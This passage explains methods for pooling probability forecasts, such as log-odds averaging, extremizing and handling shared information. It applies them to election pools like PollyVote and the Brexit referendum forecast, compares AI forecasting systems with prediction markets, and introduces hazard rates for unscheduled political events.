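Bayes' rule gives the exact amount by which evidence should change a probability. A forecaster's log odds after seeing the evidence equal their starting log odds plus the logarithm of how many times likelier the evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. Evidence measured this way can be added. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) uses this to interpret the log-odds pool, an average of forecasters' log odds, as the forecast of an imaginary expert who received the average amount of evidence.

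If n sources start from the same log odds L₀ and then see independent evidence, each one's evidence is worth its own log odds minus L₀. Adding up all the evidence gives

pooled log odds = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ − (n − 1)L₀.

The last term is needed because each forecast already includes the starting point, so a plain sum would count it n times. With a starting point of 50%, L₀ is zero and the log-odds of the three forecasts add up to 2.01, which is a probability of 88%.

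Extremizing is a compromise between adding and averaging. The forecaster multiplies the average log odds by a factor k above 1. Setting k to 1 would give the log-odds pool, and setting it to n would give the full sum. Doubling the average in the example gives log odds of 1.34, or a probability of 79%.

| Method | Chance of Yes | Brier score if Yes wins | Brier score if Yes loses | Log score if Yes wins | Log score if Yes loses |
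|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool or median | 65% | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 1.05 |
| Log-odds pool | 66% | 0.11 | 0.44 | 0.41 | 1.08 |
| Doubled log odds | 79% | 0.04 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 1.57 |
| Added log odds | 88% | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Raising the forecast from 66% to 79% improves the Brier score by 0.07 if Yes wins and worsens it by 0.19 if Yes loses. The change improves the score on average only if the true chance is above about 73%, halfway between the two forecasts.

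The right row depends on how the sources came by their forecasts. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, worked out the conditions for two sources:

- The linear pool is exactly right when only one of the forecasts applies and nobody knows which. Suppose a treaty question is ambiguous, and the chance of a Yes is 80% if an announcement of withdrawal counts and 30% if only a formal notice does. If the two readings are equally likely, the answer is 55%.
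- The log-odds pool is exactly right when both sources report the same evidence. It is also right when they have independent evidence but each states log odds twice as large as the evidence justifies, because averaging then cancels the exaggeration.
- Adding log odds is right when the sources are calibrated, start from 50% and have independent evidence.

They also simulated what happens when a forecaster picks the wrong rule, measuring how much each rule's logarithmic score improved on always answering 50%. When the two sources had independent evidence, the linear pool achieved 79% of the possible improvement. When only one of the two forecasts applied, adding the log odds scored worse than always answering 50%. In these simulations, wrongly choosing the linear pool was therefore less harmful than wrongly adding the log odds.

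### Why the average of calibrated forecasts is underconfident

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved in *Combining probability forecasts* that any weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and underconfident. *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) shows why with an example of two weather forecasters covering a period that divides into three equal parts.

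| Days | Forecaster A | Forecaster B | Average | How often it rained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First third | 33% | 67% | 50% | 67% |
| Middle third | 33% | 33% | 33% | Never |
| Last third | 67% | 33% | 50% | 67% |

Both forecasters are calibrated. For example, on the days when forecaster A gave 33%, it rained two-thirds of the time in one block and never in the other, or 33% overall. Together, the two forecasts provide information that neither provides alone, but averaging them gives 50% on days when it rained 67% of the time and 33% on days when it never rained.

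The proof codes the outcome Y as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If a source's forecast p is calibrated, the average of p × Y over many events equals the average of p². The linear pool q is a weighted average of the sources' forecasts, so the average of q × Y equals the weighted average of the sources' average p². If q were calibrated, the average of q × Y would also equal the average of q². But the average of q² is smaller by the mean squared gap between the sources and the pool, which is zero only if the sources never disagree. The event's frequency therefore tends to rise faster than q, so the event tends to happen more often than forecast when q is high and less often when q is low.

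*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) shows that the pool's underconfidence is exactly twice the expected disagreement among the forecasts. In the rain example, the disagreement, measured as the mean squared gap, is 0.0185. If the averaged forecasts were calibrated, they would earn a Brier score of 0.241. Their actual score is 0.204, which is better by 0.037, or twice the disagreement.

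Ranjan and Gneiting correct this by passing the linear pool through the cumulative beta distribution, a curve that moves it away from the middle and whose two parameters are fitted to past cases. With both parameters set to 2, a pooled probability q becomes 3q² − 2q³, so the 65% in the example becomes 72%.

The theorem assumes calibrated sources, and political sources often aren't. If they are overconfident, the underconfidence that averaging introduces helps to correct them, which Wang and colleagues give as one reason the linear pool works well in practice. But averaging corrects overconfident sources only if they disagree. An average of forecasts that are all near 98%, as the boldest Clinton forecasts were in 2016, is still near 98%, and extremizing it would make the overconfidence worse.

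### Private and shared information

The right amount of extremizing depends on how much information the sources share. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014) illustrate this with coins in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*. Someone draws a coin at random from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin. Two forecasters each see a flip of the drawn coin come up heads. Heads is twice as likely from the two-headed coin, so each correctly gives a 2/3 chance that it was drawn. If both saw the same flip, the pooled forecast should still be 2/3. If they saw separate flips, the odds double twice, from 1:1 to 4:1, and the pooled forecast should be 4/5. The individual forecasts are the same in both cases, so a formula that uses only those forecasts cannot give the right answer in both.

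Political sources usually share some of their evidence but not all of it. Suppose the two forecasters saw one flip together and one each in private, all heads, so each reports 80%. The three flips together give odds of 8:1, or 89%. Averaging the forecasts gives 80%, while adding their log odds counts the shared flip twice and gives 94%. Multiplying the average log odds by 1.5 gives the correct 89%.

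No fixed factor works every time, though, because the correction needed depends on whether the private and shared evidence point the same way. Tammet and colleagues simulated two sources that each had one shared and one private observation, and found that the best single factor was only about 1.2. Forecasts using that factor were still somewhat less accurate than forecasts made knowing which evidence the sources shared.

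Satopää and colleagues also give a formula for any number of sources. They imagine a pool of small pieces of information that together decide the outcome. Each source uses a fraction δ of the pool, and any two sources share a fraction λ of what they use. The forecaster converts each probability p into Φ⁻¹(p), the point on the normal curve that has p below it, and averages these values. The next step is to multiply the average by

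m√((1 − δ)/(1 − mδ)), where m = n/(1 + (n − 1)λ),

and convert back to a probability. The number m has the same form as the count of independent sources in the variance formula, with shared information in place of correlated errors. The table applies this to the forecasts of 50%, 80% and 65%, assuming that each source uses a fifth of all the relevant information.

| Information any two sources share | Pooled chance of Yes |
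|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| Half | 74% |
| Four-fifths | 68% |
| All | 66% |

With no overlap, the combined forecast is higher than the 88% from adding log odds, because this model assumes that the sources' information together determines the outcome, so each new piece removes some of the remaining doubt. But the forecast falls quickly as overlap grows, and once two sources share half of the information they use, most of the case for extremizing is gone.

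Satopää and colleagues show that, in their model, extremizing the average forecast (moving it away from 50%) by a small amount is more likely to improve it than to harm it whenever some sources know more than others. This is a weak argument for extremizing heavily before a national vote. The poll-based model, the traders and the experts all rely on the same polls, so their agreement adds little new evidence. Teams of superforecasters often need little or no extremizing for the same reason, since their members have already told each other what they know.

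Extremizing can also mislead when events are rare. The formula moves forecasts away from 50%, but evidence moves people away from their starting point, which for a shock is a low base rate. Suppose an event has a base rate of 10%, and independent evidence leads two sources to raise their forecasts to 30%. Adding their evidence and counting the base rate once gives 62%. Extremizing by doubling the average log odds gives 16%, which is lower than either forecast. Before extremizing a forecast about a treaty or an emergency law, a forecaster needs to decide what the sources would have believed without their evidence.

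### Counting the polls twice

In politics, this problem arises most often when betting-market traders mostly follow the polls. Suppose a poll-based model gives a candidate a 70% chance, traders who have read it price the candidate at 70 cents, and experts who have looked at both agree. Adding the log odds as if the three forecasts were independent gives 93%, but the combined forecast should still be 70% because all three rest on the same polls.

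Averaging can't create false confidence of this kind, but it can still count a source twice. Suppose the polls give 50%, a betting market also gives 50% because its bettors rely on the polls, and experts with their own contacts give 80%. The equal average is 60%, but counting the polls only once gives 65%. Adding a second betting market that also followed the polls would lower the equal average to 57.5% without adding any evidence.

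A cleaner approach starts from one source and adds only what is new in the others. On the log-odds scale, starting from the polls, this is

pooled log odds = L(polls) + c × (L(market) − L(polls)).

The term in brackets is the difference between the market's forecast and the polls', and c is the share of that difference that has proved justified in the past. If c is 0, the market adds nothing and the forecast stays at the polls' 50%. If c is 1, the market price already reflects all the information in the polls, and the forecast is the market's 80%. If c is 0.5, the forecast is 67%.

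The forecaster then compares the experts' forecast with what people who had read the polls and the price would already believe. If that is 67%, an expert forecast of 65% adds almost no new information, and the pooled figure stays between 65% and 67%. If the experts had never looked at polls or prices and had separate evidence, their 65% would count in full and raise the result to 79%.

In the fully Bayesian version, the forecaster treats the price as evidence and compares how often a price of 80% with tied polls has come before wins and before losses. If it has been twice as likely before wins, the odds go from 1:1 to 2:1, which is again 67%. McAndrew, Wattanachit and colleagues (2019), in *Aggregating predictions from experts*, trace this approach to the 1970s. Its weak point, they note, is that the answer depends on the likelihoods and starting probability the forecaster chooses.

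To estimate c, a researcher needs past contests with a poll-based forecast and a betting price from the same day. For votes with a measurable margin, the simplest test fits

result − poll forecast = a + c × (market forecast − poll forecast) + error.

Econometricians call this an encompassing test because it checks whether one forecast already contains all the information in another. Erikson and Wlezien concluded that prices added nothing to properly adjusted polls, which corresponds to a c near zero. Brazil's runoff alone would give a negative c, because market prices and the result departed from the polls in opposite directions.

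If market forecasts typically differ from the polls by 3 points and the polls typically miss by 6, the standard error of c is about 2 divided by the square root of the number of contests, so estimating c to within 0.2 takes about 100 independent contests. The estimate may also go out of date when conditions change abruptly, as they do in a political shock. Wang and colleagues cite a case in which a forecast that had looked redundant became the best one after such a change, while the previous best failed badly.

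Satopää and colleagues suggest another way to estimate overlap, which needs no past outcomes. Two sources that draw on the same information should move together, so the correlation between their daily forecasts indicates how much information they share. If a betting price jumps whenever a new poll comes out and barely moves otherwise, its traders are mostly reading polls. The estimate is rough because betting prices are noisy.

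### When there is little or no record

Weighting forecasters by past accuracy is harder for probabilities than for vote shares, because most of a Brier score comes from the randomness of events. Suppose one forecaster is typically off by 5 percentage points and another by 15, on events with a true chance of 70%. Their expected Brier scores are 0.2125 and 0.2325, so weighting each forecaster by one over their score gives the better one only 52% of the weight. Weighting by one over the squared error, as for leads, would give 90%, but nobody can observe that error when the outcome is only yes or no. McAndrew and colleagues describe a method, developed by the risk researcher Roger Cooke, that instead weights experts by how well their past forecasts matched what happened and gives no weight to those below a threshold. This method also needs a record of past forecasts.

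When the record is short, a forecaster can start with equal weights and adjust them slowly as evidence comes in. Wang and colleagues describe such a method from 1975, in which each source's weight is the estimated probability that it will be the best next time. The forecaster might begin as though each of three sources had already come first five times. If the market then came first in three of five real votes, and the polls and the experts each came first in one, the weights would be 30% for the polls, 40% for the market and 30% for the experts. The linear pool in the example would move from 65% to 66.5%.

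For a one-off event there may be no record, and mathematics can't make up for that. Suppose a treaty will collapse if exactly one of two governments adopts a new law. One forecaster knows the first government's decision, another knows the second's, and each thinks the other government is equally likely to adopt the law or not. Both honestly report a 50% chance of collapse, although their combined knowledge would settle the outcome.

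Chen, Peng and Tang (2026), in *Prior-Agnostic Robust Forecast Aggregation*, compare rules for combining two forecasts with an observer who has seen all the evidence, and judge each rule by its largest possible gap in expected squared error. If the sources can be related in any way, no rule can guarantee a gap below 0.25, and always answering 50% is enough to guarantee 0.25. If the sources' signals are independent once the underlying situation is fixed, a rule that adds weighted log odds keeps the gap to 0.0255, and no rule can guarantee less than 0.0234. An assumption about how the sources are related therefore improves the guarantee far more than refining the formula could.

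When data are lacking, a forecaster can instead find out what each source has relied on. In the three-source example, a forecaster might learn that traders are mostly reading polls, and so average those two forecasts on the log-odds scale, which gives 67%. If the experts are also relying on the polls, their forecast belongs in the same group, and the answer is 66%. If they have separate information, such as contacts inside the campaigns, the forecaster can add their evidence to the group's, which gives 79% from a starting point of 50%. If the starting point were a base rate of 30%, the same forecasts would imply stronger evidence, and the answer would be 90%.

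Without better knowledge of the experts' sources, the forecast should be a range. For national votes, the lower end is the better default because nearly everyone reads the same polls. For a treaty exit or an emergency decree, there may be no polls to share, and a diplomat, a trader and a legal scholar could each know something the others don't. The case for adding their evidence together is stronger there, but getting the base rate right also matters more.

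## Does pooling improve forecasts, and why did it fail on Brexit?

Pooling usually improves forecasts slightly, and its main benefit is protection against relying on the wrong source. It did not provide that protection before the United Kingdom's 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union. The political scientists Stephen Fisher and Rosalind Shorrocks averaged eight kinds of forecast. All eight had Remain ahead, so the average did too, but Leave won with 51.9% of the vote.

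### Pools tested on elections

The best-known political pool is PollyVote, an American project that the forecasting researcher Andreas Graefe runs with colleagues. It averages the forecasts within each method, such as polls, betting markets, expert judgement and statistical models, then averages the results across methods with equal weights. Graefe and colleagues found that the combined forecast was more accurate on average than any single method over the six US presidential elections from 1992 to 2012. In 2015 the economist David Rothschild applied the same idea to state races, combining polls, fundamentals and betting prices. Fisher and Shorrocks (2016) said they built a pool for the UK referendum because combined forecasts had a good record in American and German elections.

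An average forecast never has a larger error than its components have on average, so beating their average error proves little. When the forecasts are predicted leads, the pool beats that average only if the result falls between them. Suppose two sources put a candidate 2 and 8 points ahead. If the candidate wins by 4, the sources miss by 2 and 4 points, while their average misses by only 1. If the candidate loses by 1, the sources miss by 3 and 9, and their average misses by 6, which is the mean of the two errors. A harder test is whether the pool beats the polls alone, or whichever single source a forecaster would have picked in advance.

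Critics of the PollyVote record point out that six elections provide only six observations, and that researchers who test a pool on past elections already know which methods did well in them. PollyVote has also added components over the years. The usual reply is that equal weights leave little to tune, and that PollyVote has published its forecasts before each election since 2004. This addresses the concern about tuning, but the number of elections is still small, and 2016 gave the critics more evidence. Fisher (2017), in *Election Forecasting*, a lecture reviewing recent failures, lists PollyVote's forecast that year as a 5-point lead for Hillary Clinton and 323 electoral votes. Clinton won the popular vote by about 2 points and lost the presidency. A 3-point error on a lead is ordinary, but almost every source had overestimated Clinton's lead, so combining them could cancel little of the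 error.

Sethi, Seager and colleagues (2021), in *Models, Markets, and the Forecasting of Elections*, ran a more detailed test on the 2020 presidential race. They compared daily forecasts from The Economist's statistical model with prices on the exchange PredictIt for 13 battleground states from 1 April to 2 November. Over the whole period, the average Brier score was 0.1523 for the model, 0.1539 for the market and 0.1499 for a plain average of the two forecasts. The combined forecast beat both sources on 87 of the 216 days, including each of the last 26.

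The average helped because the two sources made different mistakes. On the eve of the election, the model gave Joe Biden a 78% chance in Florida and 67% in North Carolina, but he lost both. The market gave him too low a chance in Minnesota and New Hampshire, which he won comfortably. The average scored 0.1228 that day, better than the model's 0.1339 and the market's 0.1414.

Sethi and colleagues stress that the thousands of daily forecasts cover only 13 outcomes. Biden won Wisconsin by fewer than 21,000 votes, after the model had given him a 97% chance of winning the state and the market 68%. Had he lost it, the eve-of-election scores would have been about 0.206 for the model, 0.169 for the market and 0.173 for the average, and the market would have beaten both the model and the average.

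They also tried another way of combining a model with a market, simulating a program that started with $1,000 in each state and bet as if the model's probabilities were right. It made a profit of $2,045, or 16%, which suggests that the model captured information that the prices did not reflect. However, it would have made little profit if it had sold everything just before the vote, and it would have lost money if Biden had lost Wisconsin and either Georgia or Arizona.

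Averaging would have been less useful in 2024, when models stayed near 50% and markets gave Donald Trump a little under 60%. By the scores Crane and Strumpf report for the national race, an even mix would have scored about 0.21, worse than the market's 0.18 and better than the models' 0.25. In 2020, though, the model had scored better than the market from September onwards. A forecaster who can't tell in advance which source will do better gives up some accuracy by averaging but avoids the larger loss from choosing the worse one.

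### Pools tested on hundreds of questions

The four-year tournament that produced the superforecasters, funded by a US intelligence research agency, let researchers test pooling on far more questions than elections can supply. The Good Judgment Project randomly assigned some volunteers to a betting market and asked others to state probabilities. Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found that market prices beat the plain average of the stated probabilities. But the stated probabilities beat the market when the researchers pooled forecasts from teams, gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and extremized the result. Ville Satopää, Jonathan Baron and colleagues also found, on questions from the same tournament, that an extremized log-odds pool beat simpler averages. So people's probabilities could match or beat a market, but only with a well-chosen pooling method.

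In more recent data, the pooling method matters less when the forecasters are good. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) compares an AI system built at the investment firm Bridgewater with human forecasters on 498 questions from ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters. Forecasts from members of the public, about 49 per question, scored 0.159 when pooled by the mean and 0.145 when pooled by the median. Superforecasters' forecasts, about eight per question, scored 0.112 and 0.111. Extremizing improved even the superforecasters' median, and worked best with a factor of about 1.7.

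### Pooling AI forecasts with market prices

AI systems that search the news, reason about what they find and state a probability are a new kind of forecaster to include in a pool. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) found systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind statistically level with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single round in 2024. The institute accepts that its adjustment for this becomes less reliable over time, but a live contest gives a similar result. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems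 on Metaculus by an average of 0.26 points per question. That gap is far too small to distinguish from luck, and it was 20 points a year earlier.

An accurate forecaster may still add nothing to a market price if traders already know everything it knows. The tests disagree about this.

| Test | AI's Brier score | Market's | Blend's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alur and colleagues, 1,610 forecasts on 322 markets | 0.126 | 0.111 | 0.106 |
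| Alur and colleagues, 76 ForecastBench market questions | 0.075 | 0.097 | 0.079 |
| Tao and colleagues, 144 questions | 0.208 to 0.244 | 0.176 | Worse than the market alone |

Alur and colleagues blended the forecasts by taking weighted averages, with the weights fitted to the other questions in the set. In the larger test, the AI got a third of the weight and the market two-thirds. A linear pool's score is mathematically linked to the disagreement within it, and a gain of this size means that the AI and the market typically differed by about 20 percentage points. The AI's forecasts were therefore less accurate than the market's but seem to have contained information that the market price lacked. In the smaller test, the AI was so much more accurate than the market that adding the market price made its forecasts worse.

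Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, found the opposite. From mid-September 2026 they recorded what four search services returned for open questions on Polymarket and Kalshi, and later gave those frozen results to five AI models. Every model scored worse than the market, and even a blend weighted towards the market did worse than the market price alone. The market's advantage came mostly from questions other than ordinary sports bets, such as those about album sales and awards. Where the models did much worse than the market, Tao and colleagues attribute almost three times as much of the gap to public information the models never saw as to information they misread.

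The difference between these results may come partly from leaked answers. Alur and colleagues ran their main tests on events that had already happened, with searches restricted to earlier dates. Tao and colleagues repeated their own searches after the events with similar date filters, and one search service's results nearly gave away the answers to 92% of the questions. With that evidence, one model's Brier score fell to 0.080, from 0.224 with the evidence the same queries had returned live. Alur and colleagues checked for leaks and estimate that leaks affected about 1.65% of their search results. Removing the suspicious forecasts barely changed their score on ForecastBench. They also ran a live test, in which the AI scored 0.100 and the market 0.111, but it covered only 64 questions.

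There are other possible explanations besides leaks. The AI in the Bridgewater system chose its own searches, whereas Tao and colleagues fixed the evidence in advance, which probably held their models back. Also, more than half of their recorded forecasts were on sports bets, where the models were about as good as the market and could add little. The broader record favors the market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, examined the ForecastBench entrants with enough resolved questions and found that 442 had scored worse than the market price they were given. None had beaten it once the analysis corrected for testing hundreds of entrants. An AI forecast probably adds most where few people trade or no market exists.

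Pooling several AI systems helps less than their number suggests. *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026) averaged the forecasts of seven models on 104 football matches and improved on the typical model by only 0.0047, on a three-outcome Brier scale where the models scored around 0.5. The gain was small because the models mostly agreed. Adding weak systems can also make a pool worse. In the Metaculus contest, a pool of all 274 systems lost to the professionals by 12 points per question, whereas a pool of the ten best nearly tied with them. In the Bridgewater system, averaging ten runs of the same AI improved the score from 0.118 to 0.114, and extremizing with a factor of 1.73 improved it by about as much again. That suggests the AI was systematically too cautious as well as inconsistent.

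### The Brexit forecast

Fisher and Shorrocks's pool is a fair test of combining because they published it before the vote, weighted each method equally and kept forecasts they thought poor. The critics' complaint about components chosen after the result therefore doesn't apply. For *Final combined EU Referendum forecast* (2016), they collected the last figures on the evening of 22 June, the day before the vote. The table's last column compares each predicted share with Remain's actual 48.1%.

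| Component | Remain's predicted share | Chance that Remain wins | Miss on the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookmakers | 53.5% | 76.7% | 5.4 points |
| Volunteer forecasters | 54.0% | 74.0% | 5.9 points |
| Betting exchanges | none given | 73.4% | none |
| Models using polls | 52.5% | 68.5% | 4.4 points |
| Experts | 55.1% | 62.0% | 7.0 points |
| Polls | 50.6% | 55.6% | 2.5 points |
| Voters' expectations | 52.0% | 55.2% | 3.9 points |
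| Models without polls | 55.6% | none given | 7.5 points |
| **Combined forecast** | **53.3%** | **66.5%** | **5.2 points** |

Some of these probabilities were rough substitutes. For polls, Fisher and Shorrocks used the proportion of recent polls with Remain ahead. For voters' expectations, they used the share of survey respondents who thought Remain would win, dividing the "don't knows" equally between the two sides. Neither number measures how likely a win is. If 55% of people expect Remain to win, the true chance could be 90%. The volunteers were members of the public on Good Judgment's site and entrants in a sweepstake run by The Times. The expert probability came from a survey by the UK's Political Studies Association.

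In April, Fisher and Shorrocks introduced the pooled forecast in *A combined forecast for the UK's EU membership referendum*. On 26 April it gave Remain a 69.8% chance of winning. That fell to 62.3% by the weekend before the vote, then recovered to 66.5% in the final forecast.

Other forecasters were further apart. About three weeks before the vote, Good Authority (2016) compared several estimates of the chance that Leave would win. Superforecasters gave it 11%, bookmakers and the exchange Betfair just over 25%, and a statistical model by Fisher and two colleagues 28%. Political scientists put it at just under 40% in a Political Studies Association survey of more than 500 political scientists, pollsters and journalists. The superforecasters made the least accurate forecast despite having the best general record. The political scientists gave Leave about 3.5 times the probability that the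 superforecasters did, though this is a single event.

### The night of the count

Bettors became more confident in Remain as the vote approached. According to Fisher and Shorrocks, in *Updated combined EU Referendum Forecast*, bookmakers' odds implied a 66.5% chance of a Remain win a few days before the vote and 76.7% by the eve of it. When voting ended at 10pm on 23 June, Betfair was offering 10 to 1 against Leave, which implies a chance of about 9%.

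The economists Tom Auld and Oliver Linton later studied trading on referendum night, in work summarised by the University of Cambridge. Before the vote, researchers had published the result they would expect in each area if the national vote were tied. Auld and Linton updated a simple model with each area's result as it came in. The model would have identified a Leave win from about 1:30am. Betfair's odds had reversed to 10 to 1 in favour of Leave by around 3am. The currency market took until about 4am to adjust fully, and the BBC called the result at 4:40am. For roughly an hour, someone could have sold pounds, bet on Remain as insurance, and made up to nine US cents per pound with little risk.

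This supports the claim that bettors understood the count faster than currency traders did. The university presents it as evidence for a broader claim, that betting markets might forecast elections better than experts or polls. But at 10pm the bettors' price was further from the outcome than any part of Fisher and Shorrocks's pool.

### Why every source missed in the same direction

The polls were the closest component, and every other method predicted a Remain share 1.4 to 5 points higher than the polls did. Because all seven predicted shares were too high, their errors did not cancel out, and the pool's error of 5.2 points equals the average of its components' errors.

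Some of this agreement arose because the sources drew on one another. The pool counted the polls directly and again through the models that used them. One of these models was Fisher's own, and his polling average was also used in the poll figure. Experts and volunteers had seen the polls and the odds, and the voters in the surveys had heard news reports that quoted both. YouGov's *Only polls conducted online correctly foretold that Brexit was a real possibility* argues that betting odds merely track the consensus because there is no special knowledge for bettors to use.

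But copying the polls can't be the whole explanation, because between late April and the eve of the vote the poll component fell from 68.8% to 55.6% while the bookmakers' figure rose from 67.2% to 76.7%. The most likely other influence on bettors is the expected late swing to the status quo, which Fisher's lecture lists among the reasons the result surprised people.

Number Cruncher Politics' *Referendum reflection* (2016), a review by a forecaster whose model was part of the pool, argues that the late swing to Remain did happen. Remain gained in the polls over the last ten days and again on the day itself, but its starting level was too high. The swing was also easy to count more than once. Fisher notes that pollsters had adjusted their final figures in Remain's favour before publishing them. His model then added about 1.5 points for the swing, and bettors seem to have added their own allowance.

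Forecasters also had no recent comparable vote to use in correcting their forecasts, since Britain had last voted on membership in 1975. Fisher's model drew on 1,686 polls from 283 referendums, most of them on other subjects in other countries. It predicted that Remain would gain 1.15 points over the last three months, with a standard error of 4.83. The standard error was about four times the predicted gain, so past referendums gave almost no guidance.

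The lack of a past vote mattered most when polls disagreed. Over the last four weeks, telephone polls gave Remain an average lead of 2.7 points, while online polls gave Leave an average lead of 1.8. Leave won by 3.8, so the online polls were 2 points out on the lead and the telephone polls 6.5. YouGov, which polls online and so has an interest in this comparison, says telephone polls reached too many graduates, who favoured Remain. Fisher agrees that online polls did best but says nobody could have been sure of that beforehand, so his model started from the midpoint between the two kinds. YouGov's last poll, on the day of the vote, had Remain ahead by 52% to 48%. A forecaster who used only the online average and assumed a typical error of 10 points on the lead would have given Leave about a 57% chance.

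The same pattern had appeared in the 2015 British general election. Fisher's lecture lists twelve academic forecasts that put the Conservatives on between 245 and 296 seats, but the party won 331. The average forecast of 279 was closer than the 270 that the polls implied, but no weighted average of the twelve could have reached 331. After that failure Fisher decided not to rely on polls alone, so he looked for other sources to combine with them in 2016.

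### How uncertain should the pool have been?

We can estimate how much the links between the sources mattered for Brexit by assuming that each of the seven predicted shares had a typical error of 5 points. This matches the 95% range of plus or minus 10 points for the forecast from Fisher's model.

A forecaster could have estimated the error correlation before the vote. If the sources are equally good, with a typical error of s and a correlation of r, the expected variance among their forecasts is s²(1 − r). The seven shares had a variance of about 3.1 (a standard deviation of 1.8 points). With s at 5 points, 25 × (1 − r) = 3.1, so r is about 0.88. Seven forecasts this correlated are about as informative as 1.1 independent ones.

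| Correlation between the errors | Typical error of the pool | Chance of a Leave win | Chance of a miss of 5.2 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 points | 4% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 3.8 points | 19% | 17% |
| 0.88 | 4.7 points | 24% | 27% |

If the errors had been independent, the Brexit result would have been very unlikely. With a realistic correlation, a miss of that size would happen in about one referendum in four. The correlation estimate of 0.88 is rough because it depends on an assumed 5-point error and a single set of forecasts, but any correlation above about 0.5 would make the miss unsurprising.

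The published forecast gave Leave a 33.5% chance, more than any row of the table. The pool avoided false precision because Fisher and Shorrocks averaged probabilities instead of calculating a margin of error from the number of forecasts. But the forecast was cautious partly by accident. The two lowest figures for Remain were the share of polls with Remain ahead and the share of voters who expected it to win, and neither is a probability of winning. Without them, the average would have given Remain a 70.9% chance and Leave 29%.

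### Wrong or unlucky?

One explanation is bad luck, since the pool gave Leave a 33.5% chance. Leave's win was only 1.5 times as likely under a coin-flip forecast as under the pool, which is very weak evidence against the pool. Fisher's lecture takes this view, pointing out that both Brexit and Trump's victory had chances above 30% and concluding that election forecasting is not in crisis. Reason (2016) quotes a statement that the bookmaker Ladbrokes released on the night, which leaned towards seeing the result as just an outsider winning rather than a fatal blow to betting markets as forecasting tools.

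Fisher also argues that Brexit was less surprising than it looked. Referendum polls have a poor record, internet polls had consistently shown a close race, and the final polls put the sides at about 51 to 49. In five of the ten earlier UK referendums with polls, the result fell outside the range of the last month's polls. But Fisher knew of only two earlier referendums in which the side wanting change trailed in the final polls and then won.

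The predicted vote share is stronger evidence against the forecast than the probability is. The pool missed the share by 5.2 points, twice the error of the polls alone. Combining the seven probabilities gave a Brier score of 0.442, only slightly better than the components' average of 0.449, while a constant 50% forecast would have scored a better 0.25. A forecaster could not have known in advance that the polls would be the best component, particularly a year after they had failed in the general election. But the pool was supposed to protect against a polling failure, and the sources added for that purpose made the forecast worse.

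Fisher and Shorrocks have described the exercise as a failure, though not a disgrace. Fisher told his 2017 audience that polls had been the best indicators despite their errors, and that the alternatives to traditional methods were still no better. They repeated the exercise for the general election that June. *How did the election forecasts do in 2017?* (Fisher, Shorrocks and Kenny, 2019) reports that most individual forecasts pointed to a larger Conservative majority, but the party lost its majority. One exception was a YouGov model that estimated the vote in each constituency, and some polls also came within a point of the Conservative lead. In *First combined forecast for the 2019 general election*, Fisher, Kenny and Shorrocks (2019) acknowledge that the Brexit and 2017 pools "did not work out", but still defend the idea of combining forecasts.

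Two misses in a row are harder to attribute to luck than one, but these two involved the same country, the same pollsters and overlapping commentators within a year. It seems fairest to call the 66.5% a reasonable probability and the 53.3% a poor estimate, and to treat neither as evidence that pooling is a bad method. The pool was meant to add information that the polls lacked, but it failed because its other sources mostly reflected a shared belief about how referendums end.

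## How well are events forecast when nobody votes on them?

Forecasters can say fairly well which countries are at risk of a coup or invasion and which treaties a member might leave, but they are much worse at saying when these things will happen. Unlike before the Brexit vote, they usually have no set date and can't poll the people who will decide. A few officials or officers make the decision, often in secret, and the event may come next week, in ten years or never. Forecasters have to rely on how often such events have happened before and on whatever signs leak out.

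### Hazard rates and deadlines

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. If the rate is a constant h, the chance that the event happens within time t is

1 − exp(−ht).

The formula comes from dividing the period into n short steps. The chance of getting through one step without the event is about 1 − ht/n, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − ht/n)ⁿ, which approaches exp(−ht) as the steps get shorter. With a hazard rate of 10% a year, the chance of the event happening is 9.5% within one year, 39% within five and 63% within ten. Adding up the yearly chances would give 50% for five years and 100% for ten.

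A forecast that a treaty has a 30% chance of collapsing within 12 months implies a hazard rate of about 3% a month. If the treaty holds and no news arrives, the forecast should fall as the deadline approaches, because less time remains for a collapse. The middle column of the table shows this decline.

| Time left | Steady hazard rate | Threat that may be empty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 30% | 30% |
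| 9 months | 24% | 22% |
| 6 months | 16% | 14% |
| 3 months | 9% | 7% |
| 1 month | 3% | 2% |

A forecaster who still says 30% with one month left has raised the monthly risk twelvefold, perhaps without noticing.

The last column covers the more common case, in which the forecaster doesn't know the hazard rate. It assumes a 47% chance that a government seriously means to leave. If it does, the hazard rate is 1 a year, and if not, there is no risk. Each quiet month is then also evidence that the threat was empty, so the forecast falls faster.

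Some events have a hazard rate that rises towards a known date. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, was due to expire on 5 February 2026. It could lapse only on that day, and in the months before, silence from the negotiators was a reason to raise the forecast of a lapse. Forecasters should therefore ask whether an event can happen at any time or is tied to a summit, an ultimatum or an expiry date.

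### What should a rare event be compared with?

Forecasters usually estimate a hazard rate from a base rate. To calculate the base rate, they have to choose a comparison class, the set of past cases that count as similar. That choice can affect the forecast more than any later refinement.

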